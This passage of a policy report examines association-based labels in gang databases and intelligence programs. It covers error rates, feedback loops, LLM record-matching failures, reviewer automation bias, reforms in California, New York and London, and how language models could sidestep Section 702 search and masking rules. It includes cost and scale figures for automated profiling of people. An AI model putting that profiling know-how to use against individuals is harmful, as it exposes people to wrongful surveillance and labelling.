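Casoria and Romano's pipeline took about eight and a half minutes and cost 14 to 18 cents per profile. Chen and colleagues' more thorough dossiers cost up to $3 each, and Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1 to $4 to identify the person behind an account. These prices cover computing but not staff or purchased data.

At these prices, investigators no longer have to choose whom to look into. In the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's illustration, a two-hop chain from one phone number reaches 5,700 people. At 18 minutes per person, human experts would need about 1,700 hours to investigate them all, or ten months of full-time work for one person. Chen and colleagues' agent could do the same work for about $17,000, and many copies could run at once. At Casoria and Romano's price, profiling all 55 million visa holders would cost about $9 million.

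Contact chains can also reach more people, because a model can find more kinds of link. Text and pictures can reveal that two people are cousins, went to the same school, owe each other money or stood together in a photograph. When Congress rewrote the phone-records program, it excluded several kinds of connection looser than a call, but no similar list limits what a model may extract from public posts. If the extra kinds of link doubled each person's contacts from 75 to 150, the second hop would grow from 5,625 people to 22,500.

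Checking dossiers does not get faster at the same rate as producing them. With seven false statements in each, the 5,700 dossiers would contain about 40,000. An analyst who spent only five minutes on each dossier would need about 12 weeks to review them all.

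## How often are association labels wrong, and how can anyone tell?

Chen and colleagues counted the false statements in their agent's dossiers by checking the facts by hand or asking the people concerned. Nobody has published a comparable count for the police and intelligence programs described so far. Many figures about these programs exist, but most don't measure how often a label is wrong.

### What would count as a mistake?

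Whether Sam's entry in the gang database is a mistake depends on how "gang member" is defined. One NYPD document defined a crew as people who associate together, which would include Sam, who associates with Omar. If a member has to commit crimes with the gang, the entry may well be wrong. Suppose the police list 100 teenagers from the basketball court, of whom 95 spend time with a gang member and 20 commit crimes with one. The list's error rate is 5 percent under the looser definition and 80 percent under the stricter one.

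Investigators also seldom record the people they clear, so the records mostly cover leads that worked. A detective who phones Beth, learns that she is Adam's sister and drops her has no reason to write this down. If Beth had been a car thief, there would be an arrest report.

Predictions are also hard to check, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes. If a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, the model may have been wrong, or something may have prevented the attack. If the model misses an attacker, the attack may have been impossible to foresee.

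Outcomes can still help show how often labels are wrong across a large group. Three of the 426 people on Chicago's first list were killed in homicides within a year. Even if police attention had saved nine out of every ten people who would otherwise have died, only about 30 would have been in mortal danger, and the list would have been wrong about nearly 400.

### What the available figures measure

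An audit failure rate is the share of entries whose paperwork breaks the rules. It measures carelessness rather than how many entries are wrong, because a badly documented entry can still be correct.

The yield, the share of leads that gave investigators something new, is probably the best guide to whether a program is worth its cost. But a lead that yields nothing new may still be correct. Most of the NSA's 15 reports under the USA Freedom Act repeated what the FBI already had, which suggests that they identified the right people too late.

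A false positive rate on test data comes from cases with known answers, so it is the closest of these figures to a real error rate. It applies to real use only if the test cases resemble the real ones, and precision can't be calculated from it without a base rate. Combined scores such as F1 can hide a high false positive rate. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025) tested software for matching company records. One model had an F1 score of 95.87 percent and a false positive rate of 100 percent because it answered "match" every time. That answer gives such a high F1 score only if about 92 percent of the test pairs really match.

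The mix of test cases can also change the score of a method that works. *When Do LLMs Actually Help* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.948 for a simple LLM matching method that had scored 0.849 in earlier work, and suggests that the earlier test was harder because it contained far more non-matches.

Later arrests are an unreliable check on predictions. Saunders and colleagues report the claim by the developers of Chicago's list that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But that figure can include people who were shot. Police in Chicago solve few violent crimes, as Hollywood pointed out, so many shooters never show up in arrest data. Arrests of people on the list also rise if officers search it for suspects, as they seem to have done with the first version.

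Independent checks of membership itself are rare. *Do Prison Administrative and Survey Data Sources Tell the Same Story* compared official records on 802 prisoners in Texas with what the prisoners told researchers, and the two agreed about gang membership in 82 percent of cases. That is more agreement than critics of gang databases might expect, but prison staff can watch people all day, which patrol officers can't. For the other 144 or so prisoners, the comparison does not show whether the records or the prisoners were right.

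The table gives one figure for each program. The figures count different things, so a smaller number does not mean a more accurate program.

| Program | What the figure counts | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA phone records under the USA Freedom Act | Reports that gave the FBI new information | 2 of 15 | How many innocent people the FBI looked into |
| New York's gang database | Two-source entries that named one source or none | 37 of 136 | Whether those people were in gangs |
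| Chicago's first list | Listed people killed within a year | 3 of 426 | Whether the others had been in danger |
| SKYNET | Random phones flagged when the model missed half of the known couriers | 0.008 percent | How many flagged phones were couriers' |
| Lavender | Flagged people with no apparent association with Hamas | At least 10 percent | What counted as an association |
| Texas prison records | Prisoners whose own account matched the official record | 82 percent | Which account was right when they differed |

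### How a label produces its own evidence

Frequent stops can keep Sam on the list and also show officers more of his friends, and any friend they write down could be added too. In Chicago, people on the first list were about 50 percent more likely than similar people not on it to have at least one contact card, the form officers fill in after such an encounter. Saunders and colleagues caution that commanders had told officers to make contact with these people, so officers may just have been more careful to fill in the card, though the police files on them grew either way.

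The original formula for Operation LASER in Los Angeles produced too long a list of people, so the police added a point for every contact they had with a person. The sociologist Sarah Brayne noted that each stop then raised the person's score and made another stop more likely.

The Washington Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group that opposes Washington, D.C.'s gang database, counted 1,951 people in it in October 2022 (*Targeted, Labeled, Criminalized*, 2024). For 1,202 of them, the police relied on the same two criteria, one of which was being seen with gang members. (The report calls this nearly 75 percent, but by its own counts it is 62 percent.) The group also says the police department told officers that an entry alone was sufficient grounds for a stop.

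A small increase in stops can greatly increase the number of wrong entries. Suppose each wrong entry leads to an average of 0.6 more, through the friends officers record during stops. One mistake then produces 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 wrong entries in total, including itself. If being on the list raises the number of stops by half, each wrong entry leads to 0.9 more, and the total rises to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. At an average of one or more, the mistakes keep spreading until officers run out of people to list.

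The best formal work on such loops concerns neighbourhoods rather than people. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer and two neighbourhoods. The crime data is represented by an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour.

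Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to the red neighbourhood and 11 percent of visits to the black one. Under a fair split, the officer would visit the red one on 48 percent of days. Ensign and colleagues proved that the share of red balls instead falls towards zero, so the officer ends up going only to the black neighbourhood. If the crime rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start.

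Crimes that residents report soften the effect, because they enter the data wherever the officer is. Let w be the weight of residents' reports in the data and x the long-run share of days in the red neighbourhood. Then x has to equal the red neighbourhood's share of all recorded crime:

x = [0.10w + 0.10x(1 − w)] ÷ [0.21w + (1 − w)(0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))]

With equal weight on reports and discoveries (w = 0.5), x is 46 percent, close to fair. With w = 0.1 it is 38 percent. With w = 0 the only solutions are 0 and 1.

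Residents phone the police about burglaries and shootings, but hardly ever to report who was playing basketball with whom. Records of companions therefore come almost entirely from where officers looked, so w is near zero for association labels.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime data to simulate 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Both predictive software and traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime, developed feedback bias. The software was fairer on average and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the extra police went to White neighbourhoods, so a feedback loop does not always work against the same group.

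### Three steps, each right nine times in ten

Automated chaining strings several judgments together. Suppose a program decides that Faz's account belongs to Farah, then reads a post and concludes that Faz lent Adam a van, then infers that the van was for moving stolen cars. If each step is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the share of chains with no mistake in them is

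0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent

So 27 percent of the chains contain at least one error, although nobody would call any single step unreliable.

In practice the errors are probably not independent. If the program has attached the wrong person's account to Farah, it is also more likely to misread the posts in that account. The errors then fall in fewer chains, so a larger share of chains are fully correct than if the errors were independent. Suppose also that a reviewer reads every finished chain and corrects half of the faulty ones.

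| How the errors are related | Chains fully correct | After a reviewer fixes half of the faulty ones |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73 percent | 86 percent |
| After a wrong step, the next is wrong half the time | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| All three steps fail together | 90 percent | 95 percent |

If each step is right 90 percent of the time, between 70 and 90 percent of results are correct before review. If errors are independent, about 1,500 of the 5,700 people in a two-hop chain would have faulty results, and the reviewer would leave about 770 of those in place.

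The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewer will probably catch fewer than half of the files in which all three steps went wrong through the program mixing up two people. The details in such a file agree with each other because they all describe somebody else. A single error is easier to notice because it often conflicts with the rest of the file, as when the van belongs to a man and Farah is a woman.

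### How language models go wrong when they match records

Researchers have tested the matching step more thoroughly than the others. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) used pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians. Analysts had already judged whether each pair referred to the same person or organisation. The rule-based program in use at the time had an F1 score of 91.3 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.0 percent, and the newer models in the test did no better.

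Names are not enough to tell people apart. For example, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are both called Khalid Mehmood. They have different fathers and different national identity numbers, but the rule-based program gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

The 99 percent figure depends heavily on the test, in which 77 percent of the pairs were real matches. A program that always answered "match" would have scored 87 percent. A third of the pairs were matches that followed automatically from an earlier match. Among the pairs that were different, GPT-4o wrongly matched about 4 percent. The rule-based program wrongly matched about 62 percent, but its operators had set it to catch nearly everything for analysts to review.

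If one in every 100 pairs on an investigator's list were a real match, GPT-4o's error rates would mean that about 20 percent of the pairs it labeled as matches were real, rather than 99 percent. This assumes that the false candidates are as hard to tell from real matches as those in the test, where an earlier filter had already removed pairs with nothing in common.

The prompt also affects the results. Smith and colleagues told the models to treat two records as the same entity unless they found a contradiction. That is sensible when most pairs match and each record has several details to compare. But two accounts that give only the name "Faz" have no details that could conflict, so a model following this instruction would merge them.

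Models can also apply a looser standard as a file grows. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on records of French companies that had won public contracts. Each model received between one and 16 correct records of a company and had to decide whether a new record belonged with them. Official registration numbers, withheld from the models, showed which records belonged together.

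Given one record, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 accepted a similarly named but different company as a match 0.5 percent of the time. Given 16 records, it did so 24.5 percent of the time, though it also recognised 71 percent of true matches instead of 11 percent. For the open models, where the researchers could measure this properly, extra records only slightly improved the ability to tell true matches from false ones. More records mostly made the models more likely to answer yes.

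Han and colleagues then put one record from the wrong company in a file of four. One of the open models accepted other records from that company 31 percent of the time when the file was clean and 55 percent of the time after the wrong record was included. In Adam's case, once a program has filed one post by the wrong Faz under Farah's name, it is more likely to attribute that man's other posts to Farah too.

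These records were of companies. The effect of a growing file disappeared for Czech and Bulgarian records with full street addresses, where one record was enough to identify the company, though the effect of a wrong record mostly remained. Pseudonymous accounts rarely give an address, so they are probably more like the French records.

A nearly empty record is especially dangerous. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) warns that a single false match can merge separate groups of records, because a sparse record can resemble both groups and link them. Software can later undo some false matches. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) describes a method that checks each match against the surrounding ones. On a set of film records, it neutralised about 12 percent of the LLM's early false matches and left the other 88 percent in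 place.

There is much less evidence about the later steps, in which a model extracts a relationship and interprets it. Casoria and Romano's accurate results came from 14 volunteers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found that researchers have concentrated on collection and analysis and neglected verification and decision support.

### Do reviewers correct the machine or defer to it?

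People tend to rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem that the machine did not flag. A reviewer who accepts a false link between Beth and the car thieves makes an error of commission, and one who never looks at Farah because the program ranked her low makes an error of omission.

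The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The task was much simpler than judging a dossier, but rejecting a claim in a dossier also takes extra effort. The reviewer needs only a click to accept the claim that Farah supplied a van, but to reject it has to find the post, read it in context, and work out who Faz is.

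Explaining an AI's answer doesn't reliably stop people from relying on it too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that found explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces it. The paper is about LLMs that defer to another program's findings when they look for security flaws, so a second model may not be a more sceptical reviewer than a person.

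No published experiment has measured how often police officers or intelligence analysts correct a false association that a model suggested. The 50 percent in the compounding example is therefore a guess. Accounts of Lavender describe 20-second checks, which suggest the figure can be far lower.

### What a proper error study would need

To find out how often a gang database is wrong, researchers would first have to define gang membership. They could then draw, say, 400 entries at random and have investigators who did not make the entries check each one using evidence other than the original form. New York's inspector general sampled entries but reviewed their paperwork instead of investigating whether the people listed were gang members.

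Some cases would remain unclear, and the study should report them instead of dropping them. If the investigators confirmed 240 entries, refuted 60 and could not settle 100, the error rate would be somewhere between 15 and 40 percent. Reporting only "60 errors" would leave out the total, and reporting 60 out of 300 would assume that the unclear entries were wrong as often as the settled ones.

Readers can also misinterpret published data if its columns aren't defined. Upturn (2017), the technology policy group that published Posadas's analysis of Chicago's scores, reported that 127,513 people in the data had never been arrested or shot, and that about 90,000 of them had high scores. But the city scored people because they had been arrested. The most likely explanation is that the published columns counted only arrests for certain kinds of crime, so a person with zeros in those columns could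 still have been arrested for something else.

A sample of the listed people gives only the precision. To estimate recall and the false positive rate, the researchers would also have to investigate unlisted people. Gang members are so rare that 400 random residents might include none, so it would be better to sample people whom officers had stopped and decided not to list.

The software's error rate should also be compared with that of officers, who will form suspicions with or without it and may be wrong more often. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi asked police officers and analysts to name the people in their districts at highest risk of committing serious harm. An algorithm did significantly better than either group, according to the workshop proceedings in which Hollywood appears.

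A police department could measure how a label affects the evidence by showing patrol officers the labels of a random half of the listed people and hiding the rest for a year. If the two halves ended up with different numbers of stops and recorded companions, the label would be the cause. Police departments have been reluctant to allow experiments like this. Chicago's refused to choose at random who went on its list, so Saunders and colleagues had to construct a comparison group. In Hampton, Virginia, researchers had studied 197 cases in a controlled trial of AI for investigating high-risk people when the police department withdrew in January 2022, according to *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Person-Based Policing Practices, 2019-2023*. The researchers finished the project with simulated suspects.

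## Which safeguards have worked?

No police department has measured how often its gang labels are wrong before and after a reform, so nobody knows whether the labels that remain are more accurate. That leaves only rougher measures of the safeguards, such as how many names they removed and what auditors found afterwards. By these measures, automatic expiry has worked best. Appeals have removed almost nobody, although the letters telling people they were listed once exposed a scandal. Outside auditors have found large faults that the police had missed, and courts and regulators have forced a few big changes.

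| Safeguard | Clearest recorded result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter entry rules | New York stopped accepting association as a ground for entry in 2023 | Association can return through another officer's opinion |
| Automatic expiry | 39,395 records expired in California in five years | It depends on contact with the police, not on whether the label was right |
| Notice and appeal | California police granted 10 of 71 removal requests in four years | Few people ask |
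| Independent audit | New York removed 3,478 overdue entries in September 2025 | Auditors check paperwork rather than membership |
| Courts and regulators | London's police agreed in 2022 to remove more than 1,000 people | Cases are slow and often concern one person |
| Closure | Chicago scrapped a planned database before using it | Old labels survive in other files |

### Expiry in California

A 2017 law put California's Department of Justice in charge of CalGang, the state's shared gang database. Under its rules, the software deletes an adult's record after five years and a minor's after three, unless further police contact indicates that the person still meets the criteria.

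CalGang had 78,096 records in 2019, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2019*. In July 2020 the Los Angeles police withdrew "given the extent of the inaccurate information found", in the words of the department's *System Integrity of the CalGang Database* (2020). LAist (2020) reported that their entries made up nearly a quarter of the total, or almost 20,000 records. The state then blocked all users' access to them. By September only 45,336 records were left. The department attributed the decrease largely to the missing Los Angeles entries, so this first big fall had little to do with records expiring. Police forces around Fresno also left that year.

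Since then, expiry has accounted for most of the decline. The figures below come from the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2021* and its successors. "Other changes" is the part of each year's change not due to additions or expiries.

| Year to September 30 | Added | Expired | Other changes | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 826 | 10,668 | −1,331 | 34,163 |
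| 2022 | 1,001 | 9,197 | −1,936 | 24,031 |
| 2023 | 1,956 | 6,743 | −98 | 19,146 |
| 2024 | 1,600 | 7,137 | +82 | 13,691 |
| 2025 | 1,982 | 5,650 | −75 | 9,948 |

The large "other" figure for 2022 probably reflects withdrawals by more agencies. The California Department of Justice notes that police in Anaheim, Garden Grove and Oceanside withdrew, as did a group of agencies around San Jose.

Expiry works because a record disappears unless someone renews it. Congress ended the NSA's phone-records program similarly, by letting a deadline pass. But the police database may soon stop shrinking. Police added more than twice as many records in 2025 as in 2021. If they add 2,000 a year and each lasts five years, the database will settle at about 10,000 records, close to its present size, and renewals would make it larger.

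Some people stay in the database for more than five years. The California Department of Justice counted 9,948 records in 2025, and police had added 7,365 between October 2020 and September 2025. Even if none of those had been removed, at least 2,583 records, about a quarter of the database, must be older. Later contact with the police kept them there.

### Expiry in New York

New York's gang database also has time limits, but a person stays on it until someone reviews their entry.

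By October 2025 the NYPD's list had 8,563 active entries, down from 16,141 in December 2022 and 13,989 in June 2024, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025). In April 2025 the inspector general told the NYPD that many reviews were very late. In August the NYPD replied that the longest delay was now eight days. The inspector general then asked for more forms, and in September the NYPD discovered 3,846 entries that had never been queued for review. Staff removed 3,478 of them, or 90 percent, and renewed the other 368. These removals account for nearly two thirds of the list's decline since June 2024.

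The inspector general sampled 531 people, of whom 148 were new to the list and 383 were due for review between 2020 and 2024. At least 151 of the reviews were six months or more late, and two were more than five years late. Reviewers removed 64 of those 151 people, compared with 31 of the 205 whose reviews were less than six months late. A programming error contributed to the delays by giving many people listed at 16 or 17 three years before a review instead of two.

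In 2023 the NYPD rejected a proposal to make an entry inaccessible once its review was 60 days overdue. Under that rule, a missed review would have hidden the label instead of leaving it in place.

The October 2023 rule that ordinary contact with the police no longer keeps someone on the list seems to have increased removals. In the inspector general's sample, reviewers removed 34 of 219 adults (16 percent) before the change and 45 of 100 after it. The later reviews were also more overdue, so the rule may not explain the whole increase.

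### Stricter entry rules

At the same time, the NYPD stopped listing people for their company, clothes or usual whereabouts. The inspector general read the forms for 148 people whom officers added over roughly the next eight months:

| Ground for entry | People |
|---|---|
| Social media posts alone | 97 |
| Two sources | 31 |
| Admission to an officer | 13 |
| Social media posts and sources | 7 |

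The forms were better than those in the 2023 audit. They explained the reasons more fully, and every entry based only on social media included pictures or links. All but one had passed through the required levels of approval.

The 31 entries based on two sources were much weaker. Three officers had written 19 of them, apparently copying text from one form to the next. Typically a form stated that two officers knew through their work that the person belonged to a particular gang, without explaining how they knew. In one case the officer had pasted in the wrong name. In four of the 31, the officer proposing the entry was also one of the two sources.

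One of those four concerned a minor. According to the summary, officers had observed the young person with gang members on social media, but only one of the three photographs in the file showed another person. Association was no longer a valid ground, but it still appears to have been the main evidence. If Sam, the 15-year-old whose photograph included Omar, came up again, two officers could list him based on the same picture by giving their opinion that he was a gang member.

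The NYPD's policy excludes the proposing officer and now also requires a substantive explanation of each source's belief. This requirement should help, but only if supervisors reject forms that lack an explanation.

### Notice and appeal

An entry rule does little about a wrong label if the labeled person never learns of the label. California requires police to notify the person, but an agency can withhold the notice if sending it would compromise an investigation or a minor's safety. According to the California Department of Justice, agencies used the investigation exception three times in 2023, when they added 1,956 records.

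Since October 2023, New York has required officers to tell parents when their child is listed. The inspector general checked 80 minors added after that and found that the NYPD had completed no notifications. For 53 of the minors, officers cited an active investigation. In three other cases, there was a note that an officer had told the parents, but no form to confirm it. California allows the same kind of exception, but officers there used it for about one new record in 650, compared with two thirds of the children checked in New York. California's rate covers all ages, so the comparison is rough, but the large gap suggests that the exception had become the norm in New York.

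Even with notice, few Californians ask police to remove them from the database. In the four years to September 2024, police received 71 requests and granted 10. In 2023 they granted 4 of 15, while 6,743 records expired. People can also petition a court, but the annual reports for those four years include only one decided petition. In 2022, 11 people or their lawyers asked an agency whether someone was in the database, which then had 24,031 records.

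The low numbers could mean that most entries are correct. But a listed person may not receive the letter or may not want to argue with the police, and the agency that made the entry also decides the request.

Notice nevertheless helped expose a scandal in Los Angeles. By the police's own account, it began when a mother in the Van Nuys district received a letter stating that her son was a gang member. She complained, and a supervisor found that the officer's paperwork did not match body camera footage. By July 2020, three officers faced charges of falsifying records and more than 20 were under investigation. Her complaint was one of a handful, and it led to the loss of almost 20,000 entries. Counting successful appeals therefore underestimates what notice can do, because one well-founded complaint can expose an officer who made many false entries.

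### Independent audit

The main strength of an outside audit, as the inspector general's work in New York shows, is that the auditor keeps asking for missing forms. The NYPD discovered its 3,846 forgotten entries only because of such a request, weeks after it had reported that reviews were almost up to date.

California's audits have looked more reassuring. State auditors compare a sample of records with their supporting documents, and police must delete any record that fails.

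| Year to September 30 | Records audited | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 901 | 85 | 9.4 percent |
| 2022 | 349 | 12 | 3.4 percent |
| 2023 | 670 | 15 | 2.2 percent |
| 2024 | 750 | 15 | 2.0 percent |

The drop after 2021 does not show that CalGang became four times as accurate, because in 2022 the auditors began checking only information that police had entered under the new rules. Police agencies reviewed their own older records and sent the state written assurances. The state at first expected that review to finish in December 2022, about three years late, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 12 Responses*. The newer figures are good evidence that officers now document their entries properly, but weak evidence about anything else.

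Auditors also check whether each group in the database meets the legal definition of a criminal street gang, with much worse results. According to the California Department of Justice, 211 of the 950 gang audits completed in 2023 failed, as did 154 of 615 in 2024. A person's record can therefore be in order even though the group it names does not legally count as a gang.

When a group fails an audit, police have to delete its members' records too. But the "other changes" in 2023 totaled only 98 records, so most of the 211 groups probably had few or no members left on file, unless the state counted those deletions as expiries. The audits seem to have removed many nearly empty groups but few people.

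In January 2026 the NYPD (2026) accepted all 13 of the inspector general's new proposals. These include supervisors' approval for renewals, training, quarterly checks for overdue entries and annual publication of the number of people added and removed. Until then, a single person had signed renewal forms as both the reporting officer and the reviewing supervisor. The inspector general will assess the results in its 2027 report, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026).

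### Courts and regulators

In *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland* (2022), the asylum case about Boston's gang database, a federal appeals court examined how the police had come to label Cristian Diaz Ortiz a gang member. Ten points made someone a verified member, and each sighting with an alleged member added two, so five sightings with a friend could be enough. The judges objected that there was no evidence he had committed a crime with the young men he was seen with, and that nobody had explained why the points were a reliable measure of membership.

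The court sent the case back for a new decision. Immigration judges in the region now have a strong reason to ask what evidence supports such a label before relying on it. But the ruling did not require Boston to remove anyone from its database.

Challenging a whole database is harder. Three men who sued over New York's gang database asked to remain anonymous. Bloomberg Law's *Black New Yorkers' 'Gang' Database Lawsuit Hits Pseudonym Snag* (2025) reported that Judge Cogan refused because the city needed to know who they were to argue that they could not represent everyone else. The men therefore had to link their names publicly to a confidential label in order to contest it.

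In London, a regulator and a lawsuit together achieved more. In 2018 the Information Commissioner ordered the Metropolitan Police to bring the Gangs Matrix, a list of supposedly violent gang members, into line with data protection law. In November 2022 the police settled a case brought by the civil liberties group Liberty. They accepted that they had run the Matrix unlawfully and breached people's right to a private life, and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people who had been on it for years even though the police rated them as low risk. In February 2024 the police stopped using the Matrix.

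### Where the labels go

Closing a database does not necessarily end the practice. London's police replaced the Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment, which ranks people by the harm of the violence that police records link them to. The police say it does not depend on gang membership, which would remove the clearest form of guilt by association. But biased records could still affect who is on the list.

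Informal copies are harder to control. In 2018, the Information Commissioner found that some London boroughs kept their own lists of people whom the police had removed from the Gangs Matrix, and continued to monitor them. The NYPD says that once it removes someone from its gang database, its computer systems permanently hide the person's gang label. That goes further than deleting a name from one list, but precincts also keep their own gang records.

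Chicago's police responded to the critical 2019 audit by planning a new gang database with tighter rules, but they never launched it, and in September 2023 a civilian oversight commission voted to scrap it. The vote prevented new labels in that system but did not by itself remove the old ones, which were scattered among arrest reports and many other police records. The sheriff of Cook County, which includes Chicago, had switched off a separate list of about 25,000 people in early 2019 and looked for another agency to take it over. The county board then banned the transfer.

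Labels can also remain in a shared system after the agency that entered them leaves. When Anaheim and the other Californian departments left CalGang, some of the records they had created remained because another agency had entered enough evidence about the same people. An agency outside the system can still ask a member to search it. Members ran 223 such searches in 2023 and 112 in 2024.

The plaintiffs in New York argue that the gang database replaced stop and frisk. According to Cogan's summary of their complaint, recorded stops fell by 74.6 percent in the years after a court ruled against the NYPD's use of stop and frisk in 2013, while the number of people officers entered as active gang members rose by a similar proportion. The police told the city council in 2018 that the database had about 17,000 names, half as many as at its launch in 2013. Both accounts can be true if officers removed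 older entries faster than they added new ones. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that officers used the database as a substitute for stop and frisk.

### Is a shorter list more accurate?

Expiry can shrink a list without making it more accurate. Suppose a database has 10,000 entries, of which 3,000 are wrong, and half of all entries expire. The error rate falls only if wrong entries expire at a higher rate than correct ones.

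| Who leaves | Wrong entries among the 5,000 left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and correct entries at the same rate | 1,500 | 30 percent |
| 80 percent of the wrong entries | 600 | 12 percent |
| 40 percent of the wrong entries | 1,800 | 36 percent |

The bottom row can occur if police stops prompted by the label keep renewing it, while real gang members learn to avoid the police. In all three rows fewer people are wrongly labeled than before, which is a gain. But the entries an officer can still look up are more reliable than before only in the middle row.

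New York's current renewal rule probably works more like the middle row, because it requires a serious arrest or a criminal sentence rather than any contact with the police. When staff applied it to the forgotten entries, they had to remove nine out of ten people. Officers had been seeing labels that the NYPD's own rules no longer supported, though many of the people removed could have once been in a gang and left it.

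Removing the LAPD's records from CalGang took out true and false entries together, so it made the database more accurate overall only if the LAPD's entries were less accurate than the rest. Critics told the Los Angeles Times that other departments probably had the same problems (*California bars police from using LAPD records in gang database*, 2020).

The reforms have barely changed the racial makeup of either list. Black and Hispanic people made up 89 percent of CalGang's records in 2019 and 92 percent in 2025. In New York, they were still almost 99 percent of the list in June 2024, after it had lost more than 2,000 names.

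### Do the lists prevent shootings?

The NYPD defends its criminal group database chiefly as a way to prevent retaliatory shootings. Stratman's *Mayor Mamdani steps back from pledge* reports that after the fatal shooting of a seven-month-old girl in Brooklyn in April 2026, Commissioner Jessica Tisch said police would use the database to decide where to send officers. In May 2025, Tisch told the city council that the database had helped in the indictment of 27 members of Tren de Aragua and the arrest of suspects in an assault on officers in Times Square, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Defense of NYPD's criminal group database* (2025).

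These examples show that detectives use the list. Showing that it prevents violence would require knowing what they would have done without it, because detectives investigating a gang already have arrest records, informants and the gang's own posts.

The best research supporting the police concerns gang takedowns, in which they arrest many alleged members of a gang at once. The criminologist Aaron Chalfin and two colleagues found in 2021 that shootings in and around New York's public housing fell by about a third in the year after a takedown. This supports the idea that a small number of people cause much of the violence. But prosecutors need evidence against particular people for a takedown, and the study did not measure what the database contributed.

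Mayor Zohran Mamdani has moved towards the police's position. As a candidate, he called the database a "vast dragnet" and said his administration would not use it. By April 2026 he was citing the NYPD's reforms and seemed open to keeping a changed version. S.T.O.P., a civil rights group that opposes police surveillance, objected that reform would let racial profiling continue.

The forgotten entries offer a way to test the police's claim that the database prevents retaliation. In September 2025 the NYPD removed 3,478 people at almost the same time because of a software fault, not a change in violence. If the claim is right, shootings should have risen afterwards in precincts that lost many names, compared with similar precincts that lost few. The NYPD has the data for this comparison, although finding no effect might only mean that the forgotten entries were the least useful ones.

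## Do those safeguards hold when AI does the chaining?

Expiry rules shrink gang databases partly because renewing a record takes an officer's time, and many other safeguards also depend on people having limited time. A large language model can search, read and write justifications while taking almost none of an officer's time, so a rule that relies on people being slow may stop protecting anyone even if its wording stays the same.

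Just Security's essay on AI and foreign intelligence argues that AI weakens three American rules, which limit searches, mask names, and restrict how long agencies keep data. The argument is strongest for masking. Better logs and fixed quotas could repair much of the damage to the other two.

### Rules that depend on a person

All three rules cover messages that US agencies collect from foreigners abroad without a warrant, mainly under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Suppose the NSA is monitoring a foreign arms dealer who emails Adam's sister Beth about a holiday rental. The agency also collects Beth's replies, and calls this incidental collection. An American whose messages enter the database this way is one hop from a target.

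The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. If one target in ten had ten American contacts, and no two targets shared a contact, those contacts would total about 350,000 people.

| Rule | What a person has to do | How an LLM can get around it | Possible repair |
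|---|---|---|---|
| Search limits | Type an American's name, number or email address | Find the person from a general question | Log every record the model opens and every American it names |
| Masking | Ask the agency that wrote a report for the hidden name | Work out the name from the details | Restrict the data the model can combine |
| Retention limits | Review a message and justify keeping it | Write justifications in bulk | Cap the number of extensions |

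When an analyst searches for an American's identifier, such as Beth's email address, the system records it and the rules on searching for Americans apply. But the analyst could instead ask a model who is organising a protest. The model searches by meaning, so it could return Beth even if her messages never contain the word "protest". It could also write further search terms itself.

Official statistics might then leave out the search. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The government's report called this increase slight, though it was about a third. If general questions to a model don't count as searches for Americans, these figures could fall even as the FBI reads more Americans' messages.

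Logging could fix much of this. In a typical system, ordinary software passes records to the model, so it can save a list of what the model read. A rule could also require approval before an analyst sees an answer that identifies an American, whatever the analyst typed. But logs only help if someone reads them. The FBI's searches already left records, and the surveillance court still found "persistent and widespread" violations, including searches for political donors and people arrested at protests.

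Access control would go further by letting the model read only the records that belong to an approved investigation. An analyst could then no longer ask who in the whole database holds a certain opinion. But the model also could not find an unknown accomplice elsewhere in the database, and finding such people is a large part of the reason for having the model.

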